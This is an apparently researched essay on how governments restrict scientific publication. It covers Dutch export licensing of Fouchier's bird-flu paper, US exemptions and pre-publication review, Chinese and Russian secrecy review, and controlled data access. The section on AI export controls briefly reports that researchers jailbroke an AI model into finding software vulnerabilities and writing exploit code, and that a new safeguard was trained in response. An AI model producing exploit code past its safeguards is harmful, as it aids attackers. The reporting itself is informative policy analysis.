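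The court seems right about the public domain, but its reasoning makes that exemption nearly useless to a scientist with a new result. Journals want unpublished findings. Once published, the findings need no licence, but by then the author has already sent the manuscript abroad. An author like Fouchier can therefore rely only on the exemption for basic research, so whether he needs a licence depends largely on what "basic" means.

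Here the court's reasoning is weaker. Fouchier's team set out to make an airborne virus, but they made it to learn something, much as a physicist builds a detector. Almost every experiment involves producing some specific thing. If that is enough to make the work practical, the exemption covers little except theory and observation, even though the regulation's definition includes experimental work. Fouchier did weaken his case by also advertising the study's benefits for surveillance, vaccines and drugs. Enemark worries that scientists will call their work applied when they want a grant and basic when they want to avoid a licence.

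The court had a good reason not to leave the classification to scientists. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to control materials that could help spread biological weapons. A state could hardly meet that duty if researchers could exempt themselves. The court therefore interpreted both exemptions narrowly. Fouchier predicted that this interpretation would require permits for hundreds of papers a year on listed pathogens across the EU.

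### What the appeal court did not decide

Erasmus appealed, and in the summer of 2015 the court of appeal in Amsterdam annulled the ruling. (Enemark dates the decision to 18 June and Arms Control Law to 15 July.) The judges held that because Fouchier had applied for and received a licence, he had suffered no damage and had no legal interest left to pursue. In their view, the government should not have considered his objection, and the district court should not have heard the case. They did not say that the district court had misread the regulation.

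As a result, no surviving judgment settles whether the ferret study was basic research, or whether a government may demand an export licence for a manuscript at all. The Dutch government nevertheless told other states in August 2015 that the courts had vindicated its approach. This was overstated, since the only judgment in its favour no longer stood.

Van der Bruggen thought scientists should assume they still need a licence. To challenge the rule, a researcher would have to be refused a licence or go to court before applying. A researcher could also publish without a licence and wait to be prosecuted, but Van der Bruggen doubted that anyone would dare. A state that grants every licence can therefore keep the requirement indefinitely without having to defend it in court.

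The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences proposed a permanent independent commission to advise scientists on such work before they reached publication. The government declined in October 2014, saying that its export control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise. The academy replied that both offices are part of the government.

### A thousand people with a need to know

It is hard to say whether Bleker was right to grant the licence. Supporters of publication argued that health officials who knew which mutations to look for could spot a dangerous strain in the wild and test vaccines against it early. But the board's chairman, Paul Keim, was not at all confident that surveillance was good enough to catch an emerging virus in time. Some feared that terrorists would follow the published methods, but those methods may not be enough to make a weapon. Enemark cites research by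 Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley which found that weapons programmes depend heavily on organisation and management, and a journal article conveys neither. A less dramatic risk is that even careful scientists would repeat the experiment in laboratories with weaker safety precautions and somebody would catch the virus.

Enemark points out that there were no undisputed data for estimating any of this, and no common unit for comparing a missed pandemic warning with a bioterrorist attack. Given this uncertainty, many people wanted to print the paper without the sensitive details and give those details to the scientists who needed them, as a compromise. The American board recommended the redaction in December 2011. Both journals agreed to comply if somebody could arrange the sharing, but nobody managed to.

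Part of the difficulty was deciding who should be on the list. Two American experts, Michael Osterholm and Donald Henderson, thought a small group already working in WHO's influenza network would be enough. Fouchier estimated that the list would run to over 100 organisations and perhaps 1,000 experts. Information shared with 1,000 people in different countries would be hard to keep secret, but a shorter list might leave out the laboratory in the region where the mutations first appear.

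Officials also found serious legal and procedural hurdles to setting up such a scheme in time, as John Holdren, the White House science adviser, told a congressman in April 2012. The board had never before recommended withholding information from a paper, so the government had never needed such a scheme.

Withholding the methods would also have been unfair to the countries that supplied the viruses, because richer countries would have kept the results to themselves. Francis Collins, the director of the NIH, warned the board that it could endanger WHO's 2011 framework for sharing influenza viruses, which was less than a year old. Enemark adds that a government that hides a method it considers useful for weapons may also lead others to suspect it of building them.

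Enemark proposes a "permit for targeted export". A researcher would first get a provisional licence so that a foreign journal could have the science reviewed. If the reviewers approved but the government still thought publication too risky, the researcher would submit a list of people abroad who needed the findings, and the government would license the transfer to them alone. It would then send the findings to every member state of the Biological Weapons Convention. Enemark concedes that recipients could pass the findings on, but argues that fewer readers would still mean fewer attempts to repeat the experiment. The last step is harder to defend, because it answers the suspicion of secret weapons work by giving the full method to every member government, including any that the licensing state suspects of wanting such weapons.

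According to Schippers's letter, Bleker had licensed disclosure of the details to a small group of health experts, under strict conditions, for the WHO meeting in February. Enemark thinks the regulation let the Dutch choose only between refusal and full publication, but evidently they could also choose the recipients, though a closed meeting in Geneva is much easier to license than a continuing arrangement with 1,000 scientists.

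### The American exemption, and how to lose it

The United States handles most scientific publication differently, under National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan issued in 1985 and which is still in force. It covers fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. Under the directive, the government should leave those results unrestricted as far as possible and classify any work it needs to keep secret.

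The export controls on dual-use technology contain a matching exemption for technology that arises from fundamental research, if the researchers intend to publish it. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, this allows American universities to work even with nationals of countries the US government is concerned about. The exemption covers only knowledge, so a scientist still needs a licence to send a virus on the control list abroad.

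Under this rule, most of the argument in Haarlem would not have mattered, because applied research qualifies as well as basic research, and a finding doesn't have to be public already if its author intends to make it public. The drawback is that the exemption applies however dangerous the research is. It covers a paper on airborne bird flu as well as one on soil bacteria, so a government worried about the bird flu paper has to rely on classification, grant conditions or persuasion.

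Researchers lose the exemption if they accept a restriction on publication. Suppose a company pays a university to work on a controlled laser technique, and the contract lets the company veto publication. The researchers are no longer free to publish, so the results become subject to export control. The university may then need a licence to share the results with a foreign doctoral student in the same laboratory. A veto that a government agency demands for security reasons has the same effect. A short delay that lets a sponsor apply for a patent or remove its own confidential information does not remove the exemption. American universities therefore have a strong reason to refuse publication vetoes, besides any attachment to academic freedom.

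The same rule makes selective sharing awkward. Scientists who agree to keep some details out of print can no longer claim to intend to publish them. If the details concern a listed pathogen, sending them to trusted colleagues abroad may then require a licence for each recipient, whereas publishing them would have required none. This may be among the hurdles Holdren had in mind, although CIDRAP News doesn't name them in its account of his letter.

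Pressure on the exemption has grown as relations with China have worsened. A US presidential memorandum of January 2021 said the country's open research environment was under threat, and the Biden administration agreed. Mondaq lists several measures since then. The National Science Foundation has restricted awards to people and institutions linked to certain foreign talent programmes. In early 2026 the Department of Education opened a new portal for reporting foreign gifts and contracts, and the Defense Department announced tighter security for fundamental research. In February two congressional committee chairmen wrote to NASA and the FBI about a Stanford professor's work with Chinese institutions.

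These measures discourage openness by attaching conditions to federal money, without changing the wording of the exemption. A bill introduced in September 2025 would go further and bar federal funding for fundamental research conducted with a wide range of Chinese universities. If it passed, a professor could still tell a Chinese colleague about her results without an export licence, but she might lose her grant for having worked with him. Another proposal, which Congress left out of the defence bill for 2026, would have required universities to track some Pentagon-funded researchers after they had left.

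### Is an answer from an AI model an export?

On 9 June 2026 the US developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying AI model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners to help them defend computer systems. Three days later the Commerce Department put both under export control. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

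The order was a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, to Anthropic's chief executive. Bloomberg News obtained a copy, and Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes it. Anthropic needed a licence to export the models to any destination or to provide them to any foreign person anywhere. Lutnick expressly included deemed exports, which covered Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

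Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Under the letter's wording, Anthropic would have needed a licence to let the institute's British staff continue testing.

Lutnick gave no reason for the order. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards. The company later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that researchers at Amazon had prompted the model to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same. Fouchier had similarly argued that his methods were already available, but Anthropic at least reports having tested its claim. It ran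 the tests itself, however, and had much to gain from the result. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions another explanation, that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. That report had a single source, and Anthropic says nobody raised the matter with it.

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The export regulations let the department inform a company that it needs a licence because an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Lawyers at Mayer Brown accept in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026) that the models' reported abilities gave officials a factual basis for concern about foreign military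 intelligence, but they find no precedent for using the second provision against every foreigner in the world. Concern about those countries doesn't obviously explain a ban that also covers people in countries such as Canada.

Both provisions also apply only if there is an export. If Anthropic sent the model's weights to a server in another country, that would clearly be an export, and an employee who works directly with the weights probably receives the technology too. An ordinary user sends a question to a computer that runs the model and receives only the answer.

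The Commerce Department had long treated remote access as a service. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software remotely, without receiving its code, is not an export. In 2016 it explained that potential access to a technology is not a "release" of it. When Lutnick wrote his letter, Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that existing law did not cover it.

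The government could reply that sharing enough of a model's answers amounts to sharing the model. In distillation, a rival developer asks a model a vast number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard Law Review responds by comparing this to ordinary software, where engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rule on deemed exports doesn't cover the running version. Distillation also requires so many questions that hardly any user comes close, so it would justify a limit on suspicious accounts far more easily than a ban on every foreigner.

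The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has raised a more promising theory, that some individual answers are exports. If a model gives a user abroad the information needed to make a controlled item, the developer has sent technology across a border, much as Fouchier did when he submitted his manuscript. But Fouchier's ministry could find out what was in the manuscript before it decided, and nobody can read a model's future answers. The theory would support requiring a licence for particular kinds of answer, but Lutnick's letter named the models and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone make.

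A court might have settled some of this. CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* reports that Legion LegalTech, a Californian company whose developers in Canada had lost access to the models, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. Three days later Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first.

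On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick's post saying officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Anthropic had trained a new safeguard that, by its own figures, blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The company also promised to give the government earlier access to some future models and to show it reports on misuse before publishing them.

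Legion then dropped its suit (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). As in the Netherlands, the government gave permission before a court had made a final ruling on whether it was needed.

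## Review of scientific papers by the state before publication

Dutch officials had to treat Fouchier's bird flu manuscript as an export because they had no law that let them stop its publication. Some governments have such a law. Others get a similar power from employment contracts or orders to universities, and some only ask to see authors' work.

Pre-publication review means that someone other than the author or the journal examines a text before it appears and can delay, cut or stop it, or advise doing so. Peer reviewers also read manuscripts in advance, but they judge whether the work is sound. An author can take a paper they reject to another journal, but has no such option when the state refuses it. Classification usually happens earlier, when an official marks information held by the government as secret, perhaps years before anyone plans to write about it. Punishment comes after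 publication, when a court can consider what harm the text did.

American courts are more suspicious of prior restraint, a legal order or licensing rule that stops speech before it happens, than of penalties afterwards. One reason is that a prosecutor who brings a weak case over a published article may lose it in front of the press, while a reviewer can stop a harmless article without that risk because nobody else gets to read it.

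### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, sent the US Department of Energy an article about how a hydrogen bomb works and asked it to check the facts. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no security clearance, had based the article on published material, interviews and visits to weapons plants. Officials replied that a significant part of the article was secret and offered to help rewrite it. When the magazine refused, the government sued.

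The government based its case on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons that the government has not declassified, no matter who produced the data. In a brief that the New York Law Journal quotes, the government argued that even Morland's own original work could be "classified at birth". On this reading, a physicist who works out a weapon principle on her own has created a state secret. The Act forbids anyone to disclose such data with reason to believe that it will injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and it lets the government ask a court for an injunction.

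In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March against publishing a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb. He didn't think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people. But only five countries had the bomb, and he thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid unproductive lines of research. He gave the example of French physicists in the late 1930s who overlooked a basic feature of the nuclear chain reaction, which nobody noticed for about a year.

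Warren concluded that he should stop the article. He reasoned that if this was a mistake, a later court could repair the damage to press freedom, but that wrongly allowing publication might contribute to a nuclear war, which nobody could undo.

Warren argued that wrongly allowing publication could lead to nuclear war, while wrongly blocking it would harm a magazine. This is the best argument for any kind of review before publication, because nobody can recall a method once it is in print. But Warren's version ignores how likely each mistake is. Nuclear war is so much worse than harm to a magazine that even a tiny chance of it would justify blocking publication, and a good physics textbook might create a tiny chance. The argument therefore works only if the particular text gives readers something dangerous that they could not easily get elsewhere.

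Warren found that the article contained vital concepts missing from the public literature. He relied partly on Hans Bethe, a leading physicist on the wartime bomb project, who swore that he did not believe scientists outside the weapons programme knew these concepts. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission had made *Scientific American* cut an article on the hydrogen bomb by Bethe himself, and had burned 3,000 copies already printed.

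The magazine asked the district court to reconsider, arguing that the bomb's three key concepts (separate stages, compression and radiation coupling) were already public. Judge Warren refused. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by another amateur, Charles Hansen, that contained much of the same information, and the government dropped its case. According to *The H Bomb Case*, the ban had lasted six months and nineteen days. No higher court ever decided whether the Act can constitutionally cover information that a private citizen works out alone.

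*The H Bomb Case* calls this the first time the US government had censored a publication on national security grounds. The bonfire of 1950 is one counterexample. Another is the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which courts barred the *New York Times* for about two weeks from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War, until the Supreme Court let it resume. Warren thought that case was different because it involved old events, no specific statute, and little evidence of harm beyond embarrassment to the government.

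### Secret patents

Injunctions against magazines are extremely rare, but the US government imposes secrecy on inventors every year. An inventor who wants a patent has to explain how the invention works, so the patent office sees many new techniques before the public does. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 requires the commissioner for patents to issue a secrecy order if the head of an interested agency, such as the Navy, tells the office that publication would harm national security. The office then withholds the patent, and the inventor may not disclose the invention in a journal article or anywhere else, except as the order permits. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* notes that this can happen to a private inventor who has had no government support.

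An order lasts a year, and the agency can renew it every year by stating that the national interest still requires it. Inventors can petition for permission to disclose the invention or for an end to the order. The U.S. Patent and Trademark Office's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2025) explains that the office forwards these petitions to the appropriate defence agency for a decision. The office expects about five petitions a year to end an order and 20 to loosen one, which is very few for more than 6,000 orders. Many inventors work for the government and may not want to publish, while others may see little point in appealing to the agency that restricted them.

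The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* gives the office's figures for each fiscal year, which ends in September.

| Fiscal year | In effect at year's end | New orders | New orders on private inventors | Orders lifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 21 | 8 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 29 | 0 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 1 | 6 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 25 | 27 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 0 | 40 |

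New orders almost tripled in 2024 to 356, but 145 of these were of the mildest type, which restricts exports and otherwise lets the owner use the invention fairly widely. According to *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (2026), a law review article, the vast majority of orders fall on government inventors and contractors. Private inventors did receive only 76 of the 674 new orders over the five years, but in 2020 and 2021 they received nearly half. The Federation of American Scientists considers orders against private inventors constitutionally suspect because they silence private citizens in advance.

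An inventor can claim compensation but may have to sue for it. Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic sued in 2014 over an Air Force secrecy order and settled the next year for $63,000. The government rarely lifts secrecy orders. In 2024 it lifted 40, less than 1 per cent of those in force when the year began.

The government could also extend this power to other purposes. In 2012 the patent office asked for comments on whether it should withhold patents whose publication would damage the nation's *economic* security. Such a rule could have stopped an inventor from publishing the design of a better battery because a foreign competitor might read it.

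### Signing away the right to publish

People who want access to government secrets usually have to sign an agreement first. Frank Snepp signed one when he joined the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in 1968, promising to publish nothing about the agency without its approval. He later published a book on its work in South Vietnam without showing it to the agency. The government sued him but conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information.

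Snepp still lost in *Snepp v. United States* (1980), where the U.S. Supreme Court's majority held that he had betrayed a trust by not letting the CIA check the manuscript, and that the government was entitled to his profits. He had already received about $60,000 in advances. The majority reasoned that a former agent can't reliably judge what is harmless, because the CIA knows things he doesn't. A detail that means nothing to him may identify an informant to someone else. The CIA's director had testified that some foreign sources stopped working with the agency after books like Snepp's came out.

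Justice Stevens and two colleagues dissented. They argued that the contract existed to protect secrets, that Snepp had disclosed none, and that no statute allowed the government to take his earnings. They also objected that the majority had settled a novel question summarily.

In *Edgar v. Haines* (2021), five former employees of the security agencies and the armed forces challenged the whole system of prepublication review before the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit. The CIA aims to review most texts within 30 days, and the National Security Agency (NSA) aims for 25. One of the five, Melvin Goodman, left the CIA in 1990 and said the review of his latest book took eleven months. Another, Richard Immerman, submitted a history of the CIA in January 2013 and waited until July for a response. He then appealed against the cuts and eventually published about 80 per cent of what the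 agencies had first removed.

The judges compared the system to a funnel, because former employees must submit a great deal but reviewers may cut only what is classified or otherwise protected. They upheld it as a reasonable way to keep secrets. They also allowed cuts to information that is already public, because a former official who repeats a rumour may confirm it. The agencies' deadlines are only targets, but the judges did not think a few slow reviews made the whole system unconstitutional. In 2022 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

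Similar contracts bind weapons scientists. Danny Stillman, a former intelligence chief at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, visited China's nuclear weapons facilities in the 1990s and wrote a book about what he saw. The US government refused to let him publish parts of it, and he disputed this for years. Private bodies can also acquire a right of review by contract, as AI developers do when they sign agreements with outside evaluators.

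The argument from consent is reasonable for someone like Snepp, who knew what he was giving up and got access to secrets in return. It is weaker for someone who signs at 25 and wants to comment on public affairs at 60, and it can't justify reviewing papers by scientists who never signed anything.

### Asking cryptographers to volunteer

In the 1970s, university researchers began to invent strong encryption methods without access to the NSA's secrets, which created a problem for the agency. In 1978 the government put a secrecy order on a cipher device designed by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. It lifted the order within months, after his university and the press protested.

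The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then asked for talks. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, assembled a group of mathematicians, computer scientists, lawyers and university officials, and in 1981 the group proposed a trial scheme. Authors would send the NSA their papers on cryptography, and the agency would tell them if it wanted something changed or left out. An author who disagreed could take the dispute to a five-member committee, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser from names supplied by the National Academy of Sciences. The committee would only advise, and the author could publish regardless of its recommendation. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought the agency had not shown that it needed even this limited scheme.

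Authors did submit papers, and the NSA seldom objected. One advantage of the scheme was that the agency had to persuade people. The best-known failure came in 1989, when Xerox showed the NSA a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle describing two new ciphers. The agency asked the company not to publish it. Xerox had no legal duty to comply, but it was a large government contractor and agreed. One of the paper's reviewers then gave a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and campaigner for free access to cryptography, who put it on the internet.

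Merkle's employer withheld his paper because it valued its relations with the government, and a stranger released it. Merkle had little say in either decision. The word "voluntary" described a tenured professor's position much better than a corporate researcher's.

### Secrecy offices in Chinese institutions

Chinese universities and research institutes check manuscripts for secrets before staff may submit them. The state secrets law, revised in 2024, requires institutions to review information before making it public, but each institution runs its own procedure. Typically the author declares that the paper contains nothing secret, and a supervisor or secrecy office approves the declaration. This review is separate from the duty to report genetic data before releasing them.

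In June 2026 the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, published several cases, summarised by the Global Times, as a warning to researchers. In one case, an author who wanted to improve a paper's chances with international journals and conferences added an appendix and supplementary files without the required review. These gave the core structure of some equipment, its key technical parameters and distinctive experimental data. The ministry said this had leaked important technical details, and that the author and other responsible staff had been "held accountable".

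The remaining cases involve activities other than submitting papers. A visiting scholar kept unpublished data in a foreign cloud account, and a partner institution extracted the data and published them first. Students and researchers posted laboratory photographs on social media, and speakers at foreign conferences answered technical questions too freely.

The ministry named no person, institution, journal or field, so outsiders cannot check whether the appendix contained anything dangerous. In the cloud case, the ministry described the harm as Chinese research losing its value because a foreign team got the credit. That is a real loss to the researchers, but it differs from a threat to national security, and a rule that treats the two alike can cover almost any good result.

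Supplementary files also contain the details other scientists need to check and repeat an experiment. A Chinese author can satisfy a cautious secrecy office by writing a vaguer paper, but this makes the paper less useful to all its readers, including other Chinese scientists.

### Who approved China's papers on Covid-19

The author's institution usually decides whether an ordinary paper can be published. During the Covid-19 outbreak, China's central government took over some of these decisions. On 3 January 2020, the National Health Commission told laboratories not to publish anything about the unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan without permission, according to the Chinese magazine *Caixin*.

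In December 2020 the Associated Press reported on dozens of pages of leaked documents. In one of them, a notice of 2 March, officials cited instructions from President Xi Jinping and required researchers to get approval for coronavirus studies from a task force under the State Council. Propaganda officials were to help guide publication, and anyone who published without permission and caused serious social harm would be held accountable.

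After a task force meeting on 25 March, universities received a directive on publishing Covid-19 papers. CNN reported on it in April, after Fudan University in Shanghai and the China University of Geosciences in Wuhan had posted versions online and then removed them. The directive set stricter rules for papers on the origin of the virus. A university's academic committee had to approve such a paper first, then send it to the education ministry's science and technology department, which passed it to the task force. The author could submit it to a journal only after the task force had replied. For other Covid-19 papers, the academic committee could decide alone, but it had to consider, among other things, whether the time was right to publish. When CNN called the number on the Fudan notice, a ministry employee confirmed that the department had issued the directive and said it was an internal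 document.

The documents and that call are good evidence that the procedure existed, but they don't show whether the task force refused any papers, or how many. The government's motive is also a matter of inference. One Chinese researcher, who spoke to CNN anonymously, thought officials wanted to control the story of where the outbreak began. They may have had the more innocent aim of keeping bad science out of circulation, as many weak papers on the virus appeared that spring. But that doesn't easily explain why the rules were strictest for papers on origins, while universities could approve papers on treatments by themselves, even though a bad treatment paper could harm patients at once.

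Individual delays are harder to interpret. The Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention took samples at the Huanan market in Wuhan from 1 January 2020, but its scientists did not post a paper about them until February 2022, and *Nature* published it in April 2023. State review could explain the delay, but so could slow work or a long dispute with referees.

There is a similar uncertainty about some early virus sequences. Researchers in Wuhan uploaded them to the Sequence Read Archive, a database run by the NIH, in March 2020. In June they asked the NIH to withdraw them, and it did, as it normally does when a submitter asks. A year later Jesse Bloom, a virologist in Seattle, noticed they were missing. He recovered files from Google's cloud storage and reconstructed parts of 13 early viruses.

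Bloom could see no good scientific reason for the removal and suspected that someone had wanted to hide the data. According to the NIH, the researchers had said they were updating the sequences and moving them to another database. In July 2021 a Chinese health official said instead that the journal had deleted the paper's note on where to find the data, so the researchers thought they no longer needed to keep them in the NIH's database. The journal acknowledged the editing error, and the sequences appeared in a Chinese database that month. The researchers had also left the key mutations in their published paper, which makes it less likely that they were trying to hide them.

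No public document links the request to the task force. But the episode shows that an archive can unknowingly carry out a state's wishes, since a request from an author under pressure looks like any other.

### Foreign colleagues as grounds for review

Russia's security service has a role in reviewing scientific papers. In October 2015 *Nature* reported that a biology institute at Moscow State University had told its scientists to get security clearance for every article and conference talk. President Putin had widened the list of state secrets that year to include research that could lead to loosely defined new products. Mikhail Gelfand, a Moscow bioinformatician, recalled that Soviet scientists who wanted to publish abroad had needed a permit certifying that their result was neither new nor important.

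More recent reports concern cooperation with foreigners rather than manuscripts. According to *Russian scientists are being banned from travelling abroad*, an article on a Ukrainian news site, scientists must now clear any foreign cooperation with the Federal Security Service (FSB) and get ministry approval for trips to "unfriendly" countries. The article relays claims from the Ukrainian government's Center for Countering Disinformation, and Ukraine is at war with Russia. The claim about the FSB fits the earlier practice in Moscow, but the account of the Kremlin's motives deserves more caution. Russian scientists who may not work with foreign colleagues will not write joint papers for the state to review.

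American funding agencies have also begun to look at researchers' foreign colleagues. Since 2003 researchers with NIH grants have needed approval for any "foreign component", which means a significant part of the project carried out abroad. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Science agencies reportedly restricting international collaboration*, a trade press article that largely relays reporting by the journal *Science*, describes NIH staff going well beyond this rule. They have reportedly flagged papers just because an author has a foreign affiliation, even if that person did all the work in the United States, for instance as a visiting student. Some grant holders said that NIH staff had asked them to remove such papers from their annual reports. In one email, an NIH institute reportedly told research centres to promise that their scientists would not work with the flagged co-authors again.

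Unlike the Chinese and Russian reviews, the NIH review looks at the list of authors rather than the findings, so the same results would pass if no foreign author were listed. The papers are often already in print, and the penalty is a threat to the grant.

State review can affect what scientists publish. US researchers had international partners on 40 per cent of their articles in 2022. A scientist who fears losing a grant may decline to work with a foreign colleague who has the best samples, or may be tempted to leave a contributor's name off the paper, which would deceive readers about who did the work.

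### The rules for film censors

American courts used film censorship cases to work out how a fair system of advance review should operate. In 1962 Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to Maryland's board of censors. The state conceded that the board would have approved the film, but convicted him anyway. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) and set conditions for any system of advance review.

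Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either license the film or go to court to stop it. The censor must prove in court that the Constitution doesn't protect the film, and the court must decide promptly. Maryland's scheme met none of these requirements. The exhibitor had to sue and persuade the judge, and could not show the film until the case ended, however long that took. In 1968 the Supreme Court also rejected a Chicago ordinance that allowed 50 to 57 days to pass before the city went to court.

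The burden on the censor matters because most people won't sue over one film. If the exhibitor has to start the case, the censor's decision will usually be final, even if it is wrong. A scientist with a grant report to finish is also unlikely to sue over one paper, so the state's decision on it will usually be final too.

*Freedman* binds only American authorities, but its conditions are a useful test for review anywhere.

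| Basis of review | Is there a short, fixed time limit? | Must the government go to court and prove its case? | Will a court decide promptly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act injunction | No limit on the first review, but only a court can stop the article | Yes | In part: the first ruling took weeks, but no final ruling came |
| Invention secrecy order | No: one year, renewable indefinitely | No | No |
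| CIA employment contract | No: 30 days is a target | In principle, if the author has submitted the text | Nothing guarantees it |
| The 1981 cryptography scheme | No binding limit | Not needed, since the author may publish anyway | Not needed |
| Chinese directive on Covid-19 papers | None reported | No | No |

Invention secrecy performs worst of the American systems, although it stops the most people from publishing. The inventor has to ask for a secrecy order to be lifted, and the agency that requested the order decides.

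When a contract requires review, the majority in *Snepp* said, the CIA would have to ask a court for an injunction if it and the author could not agree. In practice, the author often sues instead, because an author who publishes after a refusal risks losing the profits and perhaps being prosecuted. The plaintiffs in *Edgar* complained that the agencies' rules lacked the safeguards a censorship system needs, but the judges asked only whether the rules were reasonable, which is a much easier test to pass.

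The Progressive case came closest to satisfying *Freedman*, since the government had to sue and produce evidence, and the court issued its first order within a day of the complaint. But it also shows a limit of the test, which is that the government may not have to prove very much to a judge who can't follow the science. Warren could not check a bomb design himself, as a judge can watch a film. He had to choose between sworn statements from eminent physicists, and he said that wise and patriotic people held opposite opinions. He considered appointing his own experts but decided that this would only give him more opinions.

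### When the reviewer has something to hide

Reviewers usually work for the organisation that the text describes, and nobody outside it can see what they removed, so outsiders cannot check the assumption behind review, that only dangerous material is cut. Goodman believes that every change the CIA made to his book was meant to spare the agency embarrassment. Mark Fallon, another plaintiff in *Edgar*, said the same of cuts to his book *Unjustifiable Means*, some of which covered material already in unclassified reports to Congress. Both authors were angry, and the judges did not have to decide whether their claims were true.

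Immerman's 80 per cent is better evidence, because he got the text back through the agencies' own appeal process. The first reviewers seem to have cut far more than they needed to, though perhaps out of caution rather than embarrassment. A reviewer may lose his job for letting a secret through, but will probably never hear about a harmless paragraph he cut.

Many authors don't appeal. Timothy Edgar, the lead plaintiff, thought some of the cuts to his book were unjustified but accepted them because he didn't want to delay it or spoil his relations with the reviewers. Others avoid the subject altogether. Any count of disputed cuts will therefore be too low, and a shortage of complaints isn't evidence that a government's reviewers behave well.

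Because publication cannot be undone, there is a strong reason to review a working method that readers could use to cause great harm and could not easily find elsewhere. This reason is much weaker for findings about where an outbreak started or what an agency did, which mainly affect what people think of the government. Officials also have the most reason to suppress these findings. To get the benefit of review without this danger, a state could limit review to methods and give the decision to someone outside the agency concerned.

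Limiting review to methods would be difficult, since a paper on the origin of a virus may contain laboratory techniques as well as dates that are awkward for the government. Outside reviewers are easier to arrange. Judge Warren offered *The Progressive* and the government a panel of two weapons scientists, two media representatives, and a lawyer or retired judge as chair. The panel would have had ten days to try to settle the disputed passages. The magazine refused because its editors did not accept that anyone should negotiate over what they could print.

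## Using sensitive data without releasing it

Some reviews before publication are much narrower than a security agency's. When a statistics office lets outside researchers study confidential records, its staff mainly check whether a reader of the results could learn something about an identifiable person or business. This check is the last stage of controlled access, in which approved people may use data for an approved purpose but the public does not get a copy.

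Controlled access is a compromise between secrecy and release. Nobody can learn from patient records that a hospital keeps locked away. If the hospital publishes them without names, a neighbour may still recognise someone from an age, a village and a rare disease, and the hospital can't take the file back. It could blur the details until nobody is recognisable, but data protected to that standard may be of little use except for teaching, according to the Government Analysis Function's *An introduction to Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* (2026), guidance for British official statisticians.

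The strictest kind of controlled access uses a secure research environment, a closed computer system in which approved researchers analyse data they cannot take away.

### From application to published table

Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) runs one of these systems, the Secure Research Service, which had 868 current projects in July 2026. More than 6,000 people are accredited to use it, according to ADR UK's *Office for National Statistics (ONS)* (2025), and about 1,900 of them are working on a project at any given time.

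A researcher must first be accredited. ONS asks for a degree with a substantial amount of mathematics or statistics, or three years of quantitative research experience. Beginners can get provisional accreditation if a fully accredited colleague supervises them and accepts responsibility for any breach. Applicants take a free course on data security, pass a test and sign a declaration that they will protect confidentiality. Their names normally go on a public register.

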